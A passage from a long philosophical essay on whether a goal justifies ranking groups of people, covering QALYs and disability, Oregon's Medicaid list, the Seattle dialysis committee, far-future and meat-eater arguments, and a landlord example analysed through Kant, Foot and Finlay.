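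Suppose a health service's goal is to gain as many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) as possible. Two patients have the same fatal illness, and a treatment would give each of them ten more years. One would spend those years in full health, while the other is paralysed and would have each year scored at 0.6. Treating the first patient gains 10 × 1.0 = 10 QALYs and treating the second gains 10 × 0.6 = 6, so if there is only one dose, the first patient gets it. If the treatment costs $300,000, a QALY costs $30,000 for the first patient and $50,000 for the second. A service that pays up to $40,000 per QALY would refuse to treat the paralysed patient even if it had plenty of doses. In practice, health services usually assess treatments for a whole condition, so the refusal applies to everyone whose condition leaves them disabled after treatment.

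The goal doesn't mention disability, but whether the ranking is derived or stipulated depends on what counts as the same benefit. If it is ten more years of life, the paralysed patient ranks lower even when nobody affects anyone else, so the discount is a premise. The two patients tie if the benefit is ten QALYs. In *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987), the philosopher John Harris measured benefit in years of life. He argued that the QALY puts disabled people in double jeopardy, because they have the disability and then get lower priority for treatment because of it.

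Peter Singer and three colleagues replied in 1995 that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the QALY rule. Someone with an even chance of being either patient expects 5 QALYs if the healthy patient gets the dose and 3 if the paralysed one does. But the paralysed patient never agreed to that gamble, and ten years may be all the life they can gain.

The figure of 0.6 can also be wrong. Researchers usually base these numbers on the views of the general public, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders do. Even at 0.9, the paralysed patient would still lose by 10 to 9. Better surveys would shrink the gap but not close it for people who really are in worse health. Peters points out that standards based on a treatment's effectiveness also put elderly and frail patients at a disadvantage, whether a government or a private insurer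 applies them.

### Oregon's list

In 1989 Oregon decided to offer Medicaid, the American health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the state would pay only for those above a cutoff. Treatments that prevented death and led to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care, then treatments that prevented death without full recovery. The commission also used a telephone survey in which, according to *Who gets to live?*, it asked 1,001 Oregonians how they saw the quality of life of people with various conditions.

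The plan needed federal approval, and in August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. His department had found considerable evidence that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's, and it considered this premise incompatible with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that one of Sullivan's examples was the low rank of liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis, which he attributed to an assumption about the patients' quality of life.

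The department accused Oregon of an unqualified judgement about disabled people. Oregon's officials could answer that they had judged only the results of treatments. *The Legality of QALY under the ADA*, from the think tank Pioneer Institute, rejects that kind of defence. It argues that a formally neutral measure still discriminates if it gives credit for restoring people to a quality of life that some of them can never reach.

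Oregon's better reply was to ask what would happen without the plan. Its Medicaid scheme then excluded anyone with an income above half the poverty line, and the plan's savings would have helped to add 120,000 people. *A Needlessly Harsh Rebuff*, a 1992 Los Angeles Times editorial, complained that the government hadn't offered any alternative, although emergency rooms were already rationing care silently. This is a good argument for having a list, but it doesn't show that the list needed a survey of what strangers thought about life in a wheelchair.

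Oregon dropped the survey results and won approval in March 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care* reported that the state would cover the first 568 items and not the remaining 120. The plan still expanded coverage to 120,000 more people, so most of what Oregon wanted didn't depend on the part Sullivan had objected to.

Oregon later resumed using the QALY. In its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022), the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, complained that federal officials no longer checked whether states' plans used the measure. Oregon had recently confirmed to the council that it was still using it. The council added that disability groups object to the QALY, not to cost-effectiveness analysis in general.

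### Giving every added year the same value

One alternative keeps the quality weights for improvements in health but gives every added year of life the same value, whoever lives it. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American group that assesses drug prices, reports this "equal value of life years gained" alongside QALYs. If we count each added year as 1 for simplicity, the two measures compare like this:

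| Treatment | QALYs | Equal-value measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a patient ten more years in full health | 10 | 10 |
| Gives a paralysed patient ten more years, still paralysed | 6 | 10 |
| Cures the paralysis of someone who would live ten years anyway | 4 | 4 |
| Gives a paralysed patient ten more years and cures the paralysis | 10 | 10 |

The paralysed patient's survival now counts as much as anyone's, but a drug that saves the patient's life and cures the paralysis scores no higher than one that only saves the patient's life. If a company sold the two effects as separate drugs, the life-saving drug would score 10 and the cure, given to a patient who now expected ten more years, would score 4, for a total of 14. A single drug with both effects would score 10.

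Using a quality of 1.0 for paralysed people throughout would protect their claim to life-saving treatment, but it would also imply that curing paralysis does them no good. Each measure misses something that matters to disabled patients, so health economists have some reason to report both. A health service still has to decide which to follow when the two conflict.

American law has moved towards valuing added years of life equally. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up a research institute and forbade it to use dollars per QALY, or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for recommending care. The same section, quoted by the asthma and allergy charity AAFA (2023), also bars the health secretary from using such thresholds to decide coverage and payment in Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people. The Alliance for Aging Research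 (2023) warned that banning only QALYs would allow other methods with the same effect, and preferred wording that covered any tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used such wording in a 2024 rule for organisations that receive federal money. The rule bars them from using a measure of that kind to deny disabled people care or give them less of it. The Hertel Report's *HHS Rule Strengthening Protections Against Disability Discrimination* explains that the rule also forbids treatment decisions based on the belief that a disabled person's life has less value. The rule therefore covers both the calculation and the judgement that Sullivan thought lay behind Oregon's list. Researchers can still calculate QALYs, and a health service can still count a better quality of life as a benefit.

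That part of the rule was still in effect in late August 2026. In May, HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) had postponed deadlines for accessible websites and apps. A lawsuit by a group of states, reduced to Texas, Alaska and Florida by late July, concerned a different provision, which requires services for disabled people in the most integrated setting. AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had switched to the states' side on that provision and that a ruling could come before the end of the year. If a court struck down the whole rule, its protection for life extension would end too, but the ban in the Affordable Care Act would remain.

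### Age weights

Health statisticians have discounted people by age as well. The Global Burden of Disease study, which Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez led in the 1990s, measures illness in disability-adjusted life years, meaning the years that people lose by dying early or living in poor health. In the early editions, a year of life at age x had a weight of

0.1658 · x · e^(−0.04x)

The weight is 0.68 at age 5, peaks at 1.52 at age 25, and falls to 0.71 by age 70. Murray explained in 1994 that children and old people depend on the adults in between. He also thought the weights were fair to everyone, since a person who lives a full life passes through all the ages.

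A child who dies at five, however, never reaches the age at which their years would have counted most. Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson, who reviewed the measure in 1997, also asked why age should be the only trait that counted if the weights were meant to reflect people's support for others. Murray hadn't proposed extra weight for doctors or people with high incomes. The weights also didn't track support very well, since a hermit of 25 would get 1.52 and a grandmother of 70 raising four orphans would get 0.71. Murray had defended the weights by how useful people are to others, but his formula set them by age, so they would have been the same even if nobody had depended on anyone.

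The study dropped age weights in its 2010 edition, published in 2012, and now measures only lost health. A government can still spend more on young parents if it has a reason to, but the study's count of illness no longer includes that priority.

### The Seattle committee

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle looked at patients' circumstances to decide who would get dialysis. Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, had invented a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so that people with failed kidneys could have dialysis week after week and live for years. The city's new kidney centre had room for only a few. Doctors ruled out patients they thought medically unsuitable, and the committee of seven anonymous citizens, including a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader, chose among the rest.

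The committee considered age, income, marriage, children, education, occupation, emotional stability and past service to the community, but nobody gave it a formula. The journalist Shana Alexander described its discussions in *Life* magazine in 1962. In one discussion, the labour leader argued that they should consider the patients' children, and that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The surgeon asked how they could possibly be sure of that.

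If the goal was service to society, the ranking followed from the committee members' beliefs about who served it. But most of the members had settled jobs and families. The psychiatrist David Sanders and the legal scholar Jesse Dukeminier complained in 1968 that the committee favoured Sunday-school teachers and scout leaders over nonconformists, and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys".

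In 1969, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended giving some consideration to social contribution. He argued that a society investing a scarce treatment in one person instead of another may consider the likely return. James Childress objected a year later that such comparisons reduce people to their social roles, and he recommended a lottery among medically suitable patients. Congress made the committee unnecessary in 1972 by extending Medicare to nearly everyone with kidney failure.

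### Health workers in a pandemic

Usefulness became a criterion for rationing again in March 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. That month, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues published *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*. Their main goal was to save the most lives, taking into account how long survivors could expect to live. They recommended that tests, masks, intensive care and vaccines go first to health workers and others who kept critical services running, "not because they are somehow more worthy", but because other patients depended on them.

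This has the same form as the flood agency's argument for the first nurse, who ranked above the carpenter only because she would go on to save other lives. In Seattle, a record of teaching Sunday school could have counted in a patient's favor even if the patient would never do anything for anyone again, because it concerned the past.

The word "instrumental" partly fits both cases, because Seattle's concern for dependent children was also a concern about effects on others. It was probably the committee's most sympathetic reason. The pandemic case is easier to defend because the benefit is of the same kind as the thing being rationed. A mask for a nurse prevents deaths, which was the aim of the guidance. The Seattle committee had to weigh a marriage against a university degree, with no agreed way to compare them and no way for a rejected patient to check the result.

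The distinction is weakest for ventilators, because a nurse who gets a mask can work tomorrow but one who needs a ventilator may be ill for months. If she would save one further life at work but has only a 5 per cent chance of returning before the emergency ends, her expected contribution is 0.05 lives. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledged this doubt but defended giving her priority, partly because she had accepted a high risk to save others and partly because the promise of a ventilator might discourage absenteeism.

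The argument about absenteeism is still instrumental, but it concerns the policy's effect on other workers. Rewarding a health worker for the risk she took means judging her past conduct, as the Seattle committee sometimes did with its candidates. This is narrower than judging her whole life, since she took the risk for the sort of people now competing with her for the ventilator, but it contradicts the claim that only her future usefulness counts. New York's 2015 guidelines had refused health workers priority for ventilators, partly because those sick enough to need one were unlikely to return to work in time. If the goal is to save the most lives, New York's rule seems better unless giving health workers priority would greatly reduce absenteeism.

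Disabled patients can also lose out under a goal that counts every survivor equally. If one patient has an 80 per cent chance of surviving with a ventilator and another has 40 per cent because of a long-standing lung condition, the first gets it, without the doctor judging the quality of anyone's life. Alabama's 2010 emergency plan went much further, listing people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for ventilators. Disability groups complained in 2020, and federal officials closed the case after the state confirmed it had withdrawn the plan. Intellectual disability is a weak predictor of whether someone will survive on a ventilator, so the goal of saving lives didn't support that exclusion.

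### Saving lives for the sake of the far future

The case for the nurse rests on what she would do in the next few weeks. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, considered what a person's survival might change over millions of years. His goal was to bring about the best consequences for the world as a whole, including everyone who might live in the future. The argument that made this philosophy dissertation notorious takes up one paragraph, and runs roughly as follows:

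1. Humanity may survive for millions of years or longer, so most of the value at stake lies in the far future.
2. Saving someone's life has ripple effects. The person works, trades, teaches and has ideas, and so changes the lives of others, who change the lives of others in turn.
3. If these effects last long enough, they can outweigh the benefit to the person saved.
4. Rich countries produce substantially more innovation and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects.
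5. Other things being equal, then, saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important.

Beckstead derives the ranking entirely from the two lives' effects on other people, and writes that by ordinary humanitarian standards they are about equally important to save. He discusses only how good the consequences are and leaves aside justice, special obligations and who should make sacrifices. He doesn't have great confidence in his main thesis, and says only that the conclusion about rich countries now seems more plausible to him.

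Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once supported this way of thinking, argued in 2021 that it could reinforce racial inequality by directing help to people who are already rich. Defenders replied that Beckstead had made an abstract comparison with everything else held equal, and that concern for the far future doesn't commit anyone to giving money to rich people. They are right about what he wrote, but that condition doesn't make the comparison harmless, because someone who believes the comparison has a reason to favour the richer patient whenever the costs are the same.

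The costs are very rarely the same. The best charities in poor countries can save a life for something like $5,000, while rich countries often spend more than $1 million to prevent a death. If the direct benefit of saving a life is 1, and the ripple effects are worth R in the rich country and P in the poor one, a dollar does more good in the rich country only if

(1 + R) / 1,000,000 > (1 + P) / 5,000

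The life in the rich country would have to be worth more than 200 times as much in total. If P were 10, for example, R would have to exceed 2,199. Beckstead offers no estimate near that, and differences in productivity alone wouldn't be enough. Even if only output counted, a worker who produced 20 times as much would fall short by a factor of ten. A donor who accepted his argument could therefore keep giving to malaria charities.

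Apart from cost, the argument also has a gap between its evidence and its thesis. Beckstead distinguishes between speeding up development and changing its direction, and he argues that direction matters most in the long run, but innovation and productivity are mainly evidence about speed. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, for example, someone else would have done so a little later, so the invention mainly brought progress forward. More innovation could also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Beckstead concedes that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach into the far future, or how positive they are.

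Even if rich countries have larger ripple effects on average, the average is a poor guide to a particular patient's influence. A retired accountant in Zurich may have far less influence on the future than a young engineer in Lagos. The ranking of countries could also change. In the twelfth century, the same reasoning would probably have favoured people in Baghdad over people in London.

### Saving people who eat meat

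Beckstead came to think that reducing suffering in factory farms was less important than he had supposed, because he expected it to have few ripple effects. People who count the suffering itself face a different difficulty, because saving a person who eats meat may add to total suffering if farmed animals have miserable lives. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time, calls this the meat-eating problem and traces the first explicit description to a 2009 post.

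Plant (2022), in *The Meat Eater Problem*, gives the fullest philosophical analysis. He addresses people who already believe that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes, and asks whether they can also believe that everyone must rescue a drowning stranger. To keep the sum simple, he assumes that meat eaters eat only chicken. American farms account for about 1.44 billion years of chicken life annually, or roughly five for each American. If h is a person's average happiness in a year and c is a chicken's average unhappiness, each further year of a meat eater's life changes the total by

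h − 5c

This is negative unless people are more than five times as happy as chickens are unhappy. Plant finds it plausible that the two are about equal, since most of his waking hours feel only mildly good and many broiler chickens spend their last weeks in chronic pain. In that case, a 30-year-old man with 40 years left to live would cause as much unhappiness in eight years as he had happiness left to enjoy. So strangers who eat meat would rank below vegans in a rescue, and people in countries where meat consumption is high would rank below people in countries where it is low.

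Plant considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. Someone might value friendship and knowledge as well as happiness, but if people are about as happy as chickens are unhappy, those other goods would have to be worth four times as much as happiness in an average life. Someone might instead count a chicken's welfare for less than a person's, but the discount would have to be at least 80 per cent. For saving the man of 30 to do more good than harm, laboratory-grown meat would have to replace farms within eight years. He could also be saved and then asked to stop eating chicken, but Plant expects most people would ignore the request.

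Plant's conclusion depends almost entirely on the comparison of happiness, which he has no way to measure. He admits this, and claims only that people who object to factory farming can't dismiss the conclusion out of hand. He answers the charge of speculation by saying that they already rely on a similar guess when they decide that meat isn't worth the suffering. That's a fair reply, but their guess can be much rougher, because almost any serious suffering outweighs the small loss of giving up chicken, whereas a person left to drown loses their life.

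In *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, the forum writer Vasco Grilo tried to estimate the size of the problem in different countries. GiveWell recommends charities that save lives cheaply, mostly in poor countries. Grilo combined the 2022 supply of poultry and farmed fish and shrimp with estimates of how those animals' suffering compares with human happiness. He concluded that the suffering the average person caused these animals was 15.5 times that person's own happiness. The figure was 34.6 for China, 5.17 for India and 2.31 for Nigeria. If the animals suffer less than 43 per cent as much as he calculated, the average Nigerian's happiness is greater than the suffering that person causes. The people whom GiveWell's charities help are also poorer than the average Nigerian and probably eat less meat.

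A GiveWell employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, said he would reject any weight for animals that made saving children's lives a bad thing, though he had no tight philosophical defence of this. Another commenter called that motivated reasoning. But people often have more reason to trust a firm moral conviction than a chain of guesses about the feelings of shrimp, and he was at least open about which he trusted. A third commenter pointed out that the problem doesn't depend on utilitarianism, since anyone who compares human benefits with animal suffering could face it. A fourth worried that the same reasoning would count against consumer-safety laws and emergency care for people who can't pay.

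*How do you deal with the meat eater problem?* includes the reply that when someone gives to a health charity, the biggest harm to animals is that the money didn't go to an animal charity, and that any extra meat eaten by the people it saves is a small harm by comparison. A donor who accepts this may choose to support animals because of the good the money can do there, without needing a view on whether the lives of the people saved are bad for the world.

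### When wild animals change the sign

Both Plant's calculation and Grilo's country figures leave out wild animals. Plant set them aside as too uncertain. By June 2025, in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, Grilo no longer expected the meat-eating problem to be a concern, because he had begun to count the tiny animals in the soil. More people need more food, so more wild land becomes fields and pasture. Fewer of these animals live there, which is an improvement if their lives are bad.

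Grilo (2025), in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way*, assumes that an animal's capacity for welfare grows with the square root of its number of neurons, so an animal with 100 times as many neurons has ten times the capacity. A nematode, a microscopic worm with a few hundred neurons, then has roughly a twenty-thousandth of a person's capacity. He also assumes that the average soil animal has negative welfare, a quarter as far below zero as a fully happy one's is above it. He uses guesses by Gemini 2.5, a Google language model, for the kinds of land that farms would replace.

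On these assumptions, a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities gains 0.0123 QALYs for people and prevents 539 million years of soil-animal life, which he values at 7,500 QALYs. Nematodes account for 93 per cent of that. Simple arithmetic with his inputs shows what happens when the list of animals or the assumption about nematodes changes:

| Whose welfare counts | Result per dollar, in QALYs |
|---|---|
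| The people saved | +0.0123 |
| People and farmed animals, using the Nigerian figure of 2.31 | −0.016 |
| People and soil animals, if soil animals have bad lives | about +7,500 |
| The same, if nematodes have lives as good as Grilo assumed they were bad | about −6,450 |

The result for farmed animals is only rough, because it combines two estimates that Grilo made with different assumptions about animals' capacities. But the soil animals outnumber everyone else so heavily that no plausible correction to the farmed animal result would matter. The overall result reverses, with the total turning negative, once the average nematode's welfare reaches about 2 per cent of a fully happy nematode's, even if the other soil animals' lives are still bad.

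The same assumptions also lead to the odd result that buying beef does more than three times as much good per dollar as campaigning to free hens from cages, because cattle take up so much land. Grilo (2025), in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?*, goes on to compare foods such as chicken, eggs and tofu similarly. The use of neuron counts is also open to doubt, as Grilo himself cites a report by Adam Shriver that found no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict capacities relevant to welfare.

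Grilo thinks it more likely than not that soil animals have bad lives, but he can easily imagine nematodes having good ones, and he recommends research on the question. Until someone answers it, his figures can't show whether saving a child in Nigeria makes things better or worse for animals. They also can't support the ranking of countries that the farmed-animal figures suggested, because the people who need the most farmland could come first or last depending on whether soil animals have good or bad lives.

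## Does having a goal justify the judgement or the treatment?

The people who ranked groups in medicine and charity mostly had goals that others respect, such as saving lives or preventing suffering. That respect makes it hard to tell whether merely having a goal helps justify a ranking, so a more ordinary goal is a better test. Suppose a landlord cares only about getting as much rent as he can. His past tenants came from two invented countries, Freedonia and Ruritania. The Freedonians paid more reliably, so he puts Freedonian applicants first. When Anton, a Ruritanian, asks about a flat, the landlord tells him that Ruritanians are bad and that a landlord ought to avoid them. If anyone asks him to justify this, he cites his goal.

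### Advice for doctors and poisoners

Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), distinguished two kinds of "ought". A hypothetical imperative applies to people only if they want something. For example, "You ought to take the early train" no longer applies to someone who turns out not to want to go anywhere. A categorical imperative, such as the duty not to make false promises, applies whatever anyone wants. The British philosopher Philippa Foot explains in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* that Kant counted as hypothetical both rules of skill, which serve whatever purpose a person has, and rules of prudence, which serve the person's own happiness.

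Kant remarked that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are of equal value, so far as each set achieves its purpose. The landlord's "ought" is likewise a rule of skill. It may be excellent advice about rent without justifying his goal or the treatment.

"Bad" also needs a noun to complete it. Peter Geach pointed out in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" and "bad" work like "big" rather than "red". A red car that is a taxi is a red taxi, but a big flea is an animal without being a big animal, because the standard for "big" comes from the noun. In the same way, a good burglar who is also a father needn't be a good father. Geach concluded that a thing can only be good or bad as a particular kind of thing.

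So even if Anton would be a bad tenant, it wouldn't follow that he was a bad neighbour, a bad doctor or a bad man. The word "tenant" also limits which standard the landlord can use. A tenant who pays on time but floods the flat below every month is a bad tenant, even if the landlord loses no money.

### "Ought" as a claim about what works

Finlay (2008), in *Oughts and ends*, goes further and proposes that every "ought" is relative to an end, meaning some state of affairs that an act might bring about. His example is Max, who is running from the police. Max can mingle with the crowd or slip out of the back door. On Finlay's end-relational theory, Max ought to do a in order to bring about E if

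P(a | E) > P(b | E) for every relevant alternative b

with the circumstances held fixed. Roughly, if we learned only that Max had escaped, the act he ought to have chosen is the one he most probably did choose.

This seems backwards, since advice should depend on how well each act works, not on what Max is likely to do. If the crowd works 60 per cent of the time and the door 80 per cent, but Max picks the crowd nine times out of ten, then 87 per cent of his escapes will be through the crowd, although the door is the better choice. To avoid this, Finlay ignores Max's habits and treats the options as equally likely beforehand. The door then accounts for 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57 per cent, of the escapes, so on Finlay's account Max ought to use the door.

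Nothing here implies that Max ought to escape. He may have a duty to surrender, in which case he ought to use the door in order to evade arrest, but ought not to use it if he is to do his duty. Finlay notes that someone can judge that a murderer ought to use poison in order to avoid detection without approving of poison. "Good" works similarly. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Confusion of Tongues*, the book in which Finlay developed the theory, gives the example of a hammer, which is good if it is effective for driving in nails.

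One objection is that the surest way for Max to evade arrest might be to shoot himself, and nobody would advise that. Finlay replies that speakers usually have a fuller end in mind, such as evading arrest unharmed, or have already excluded some options. Likewise, if hiring thugs would get the landlord more rent and he refuses to consider it, rent isn't his only goal.

### How "bad for my rent" becomes "bad"

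The landlord's remark to Anton could have developed in five steps:

1. "Letting to Ruritanians is bad for my rent." This is a goal-relative judgement, and his records are evidence for it.
2. "Letting to Ruritanians is bad." He says this to his accountant, who supplies the missing words because they have been talking about rent all morning. The sentence is shorter but means the same.
3. He says the same sentence to Anton, who doesn't care about the landlord's income. Anton can't supply a goal that they share, so the sentence sounds like an unqualified judgement.
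4. "Ruritanians are bad." The landlord was judging an act, and now he is judging people.
5. "Ruritanians matter less, so there's nothing wrong with treating them worse."

On Finlay's theory, a listener who hears an "ought" with no stated goal looks for one in the conversation, the purpose of the thing under discussion, or the aims of the person being advised. If none of these supplies a goal, the listener assumes an end that everyone present urgently cares about. Sometimes there is obviously no such end, and the speaker is talking as though there were. Finlay compares this to a parent who announces, "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" when somebody just has. The parent is demanding that the family make the statement true. Similarly, a speaker who talks as though the listeners shared an end is demanding that they share it.

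On this account, the landlord demands that Anton share his concern for the rent when he leaves out the goal. Anton can refuse without having overlooked any fact. The demand is persuasive because it uses the same words as a claim that was true in the accountant's office. If Anton asks "Bad for what?", the landlord has to go back to the first step, which his evidence supports.

Stating the goal explicitly also exposes the flaw in the argument "People should avoid what is bad, and Ruritanians are bad, so people should avoid Ruritanians." The first premise is plausible only if "bad" means bad overall, but the landlord's records support only the claim "Ruritanians are bad for my rent". The conclusion does not follow, because the two premises use "bad" in different senses.

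Finlay's theory has counterintuitive consequences. "Suffering ought not to be inflicted on innocent people" doesn't seem to recommend a means to any further end. Finlay suggests that the end may be the same as the thing recommended, so that the sentence is trivially true and people use it to make a demand. He also denies that there is an "ought" independent of all ends. Cepheus, a mythical king, must sacrifice either his kingdom or his daughter. If these were the only two things he cared about, he could decide between them, but Finlay accepts that he couldn't intelligibly ask which he ought to choose.

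*Weight for Stephen Finlay* (2013) argues that Finlay's theory of "ought" fits badly with the idea that if someone ought to do something, the balance of reasons must favour it. A review of his book *Confusion of Tongues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether he has explained "ought" in purely natural terms. Finlay concedes that he has shown only that people could use "ought" as his theory describes, and that most speakers don't think they are talking about ends.

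The landlord's judgement is no better justified if Finlay is wrong. In that case there may be such a thing as being simply bad, but the landlord would need evidence that Ruritanians are bad in that sense, and his rent book wouldn't provide it.

### Consistent, true and entitled

The landlord might be citing his goal to show that his judgement is consistent with it, that the judgement is true, or that he is entitled to act on the judgement.

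Suppose the landlord charges $12,000 a year in rent. Reliable tenants from either country pay 99 per cent of it, and unreliable ones pay 79 per cent. Among the applicants, 80 per cent of Freedonians and 65 per cent of Ruritanians are reliable. If the landlord knows only their nationalities, he can expect $11,400 from Clara, a Freedonian, and $11,040 from Anton, a Ruritanian, so choosing Clara is consistent with his goal.

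But he could call Clara's previous landlord, which costs him $20 of his time and reveals whether she is reliable. If she is, he takes her, and if she isn't, he takes Anton. His expected rent is then

0.8 × $11,880 + 0.2 × $11,040 = $11,712

which is $292 better than choosing Clara unseen, after paying for the call. A landlord who ranks by nationality and stops there isn't even serving his own goal. And if he also calls Anton's previous landlord and finds that both applicants are reliable, they tie at $11,880. Should he still insist on Clara because she is Freedonian, he wants something besides rent.

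Whether the landlord's judgement is true depends on which judgement he means. Ruritanians do pay less on average, 92 per cent of what they owe against 95 per cent. "Anton will pay less than Clara" has a 28 per cent chance of being true, because it requires Clara to be reliable and Anton not to be (0.8 × 0.35). "Ruritanians are bad tenants" is false on the landlord's own figures, because most of them are reliable and "worse on average" doesn't mean "bad". Nothing in his rent book is evidence for or against "Ruritanians are worth less".

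If his records were ten years out of date, the ranking could follow from his goal and beliefs and still be false. Any ranking of groups follows from some utility function, so showing that this one follows from his does little to justify it.

Whether the landlord is entitled to turn someone away depends on facts other than his goal. His best argument is that he owns the flat. Ownership does give him a good deal of discretion, and he may turn away someone who can't pay. But that entitlement comes from owning the flat, not from wanting as much rent as possible. If the goal were enough, anyone who shared it, such as his mother, could choose his tenants too. Ownership is also limited by the claims of other people, who need homes and can't build their own. Anton can do something about a refusal because of unpaid rent, but not about one because of his passport. If most landlords reason the same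 way, he may have nowhere to go.

A British court dealt with a similar case in 2017. Fergus Wilson, who owned hundreds of houses in Kent, had told his letting agent not to accept "coloured" tenants, explaining that the smell of curry was expensive to remove from carpets. The judge ruled that the policy was unlawful and ordered Wilson not to apply it. He didn't have to decide whether Wilson sincerely wanted to save money or whether the policy would save it. The law can be wrong about morality, but its approach seems right here, because a rejected family doesn't have to accept a landlord's wish to save on carpets, however sincere, as a reason for turning them away.

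The landlord may believe what his records show, but Anton can still object to being turned away to save the cost of a phone call. Ruth could object in the same way if the agency refused to pay for a second test.

### If reason can't criticise goals

Philosophers disagree about whether a goal can itself be irrational or mistaken, and some of their views look more favourable to the landlord than others.

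Humeans share David Hume's view that reason can't find fault with an ultimate goal. Their case is strongest when we try to argue with someone who doesn't care. Bernard Williams imagined a man who treats his wife badly and has no desire that treating her better would satisfy. Williams thought we could call the man selfish, brutal and many other things, but that it would be bluster to add that he had overlooked a reason to be nicer. A Humean can say the same about the landlord.

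On the Humean view, reason can't condemn the landlord's goal, but it can't endorse it either, so the view gives him no right to anything. Reason also can't condemn or endorse Anton's goal of finding a home, or a tenants' union's goal of driving the landlord out of business.

Gilbert Harman's *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) argues that when we say someone morally ought to do something, we assume that they share certain intentions with us, and that these intentions form a sort of tacit agreement. His best evidence is that most people think the duty not to harm others is much stronger than the duty to help them, which is otherwise hard to explain. Rich and poor alike gain from an agreement not to harm each other, but the rich would give more than they got under an equally strong agreement to help. A compromise between them would therefore include a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty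 to help.

The landlord relies on agreements when he expects his tenants to honour their leases and his neighbours not to break his windows. If the same understanding includes fair dealing, it applies to him however much he cares about rent. If he is outside every agreement, Harman's theory may leave us unable to say that he morally ought to behave differently, but he also has no basis for claiming that he is morally permitted to act as he does. The theory is less helpful to Anton, because a bargain reflects the power of the people who made it, and Ruritanians who arrived last year may have had no part in it. Anyone who thinks this would make the bargain unfair is judging it by a standard from outside it.

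### Foot's volunteers

Foot argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that a "should" can apply to people regardless of their desires without giving them a reason to do as it requires. Her example was etiquette. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't take it back when the member says that he is resigning tomorrow and doesn't mind what people think. Yet hardly anyone believes that the rules of clubs give everyone a reason to obey them. Many philosophers thought that moral judgements must be categorical because we don't withdraw them when we learn that somebody doesn't care, but the same is true of etiquette.

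Foot couldn't find anything that would give morality more authority than etiquette. According to Hauptli's (2013) notes on *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, she traced the special force of moral imperatives to the way people teach them. She concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to follow it may be a villain without being inconsistent.

Her critics worried that people would then be free to desert morality whenever they liked. Foot answered with the example of the siege of Leningrad, whose citizens kept the city going out of devotion to it. They weren't troubled that their defence depended on other people happening to share that devotion. She thought we should see ourselves as volunteers for liberty and justice, not as conscripts. Her earlier essay had suggested such a moral system. Beck (1971), in *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical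 Imperatives*, describes one version, in which "should" applies only where an act furthers the agent's own interests or desires. It could work in practice if people shared enough of those interests or desires.

On Foot's view, the landlord may have no reason to treat Anton fairly if he doesn't care about fairness. That may make hers seem the most lenient of these views, but as her comparison with etiquette shows, not caring about fairness doesn't make him fair, just as not caring about etiquette doesn't make a guest polite. Whether or not he cares, the judgement that he shouldn't turn Anton away still stands, and everyone else still has reason to stop him.

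Foot later changed her mind. In her essay *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?*, quoted in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she blamed her earlier difficulties on "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action". She accepted her critics' charge that she had made moral standards objective but left the reasons to follow them subjective. Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot on Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (2021) describes her better-known moral philosophy, which starts from the natural facts of human life.

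### Does adopting a goal create a reason?

The landlord might try a more direct argument. If he aims at the highest rent, he ought to turn Ruritanians away. He does aim at it. Therefore he ought to turn them away.

Logicians call this pattern modus ponens, and it usually works, but here it justifies too much. Finlay observes that the same reasoning would justify poisoning our children or gambling away everything we own, if we happened to intend something that required it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman called this kind of inference bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. People can't give themselves a reason to do something just by deciding on a goal that it serves, because then anyone could justify cruelty by becoming determined enough to be cruel.

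John Broome's reply, in *Normative Requirements* (1999), is to move the "ought":

- Narrow: if you intend the end, you ought to take the means.
- Wide: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend the end, you take the means.

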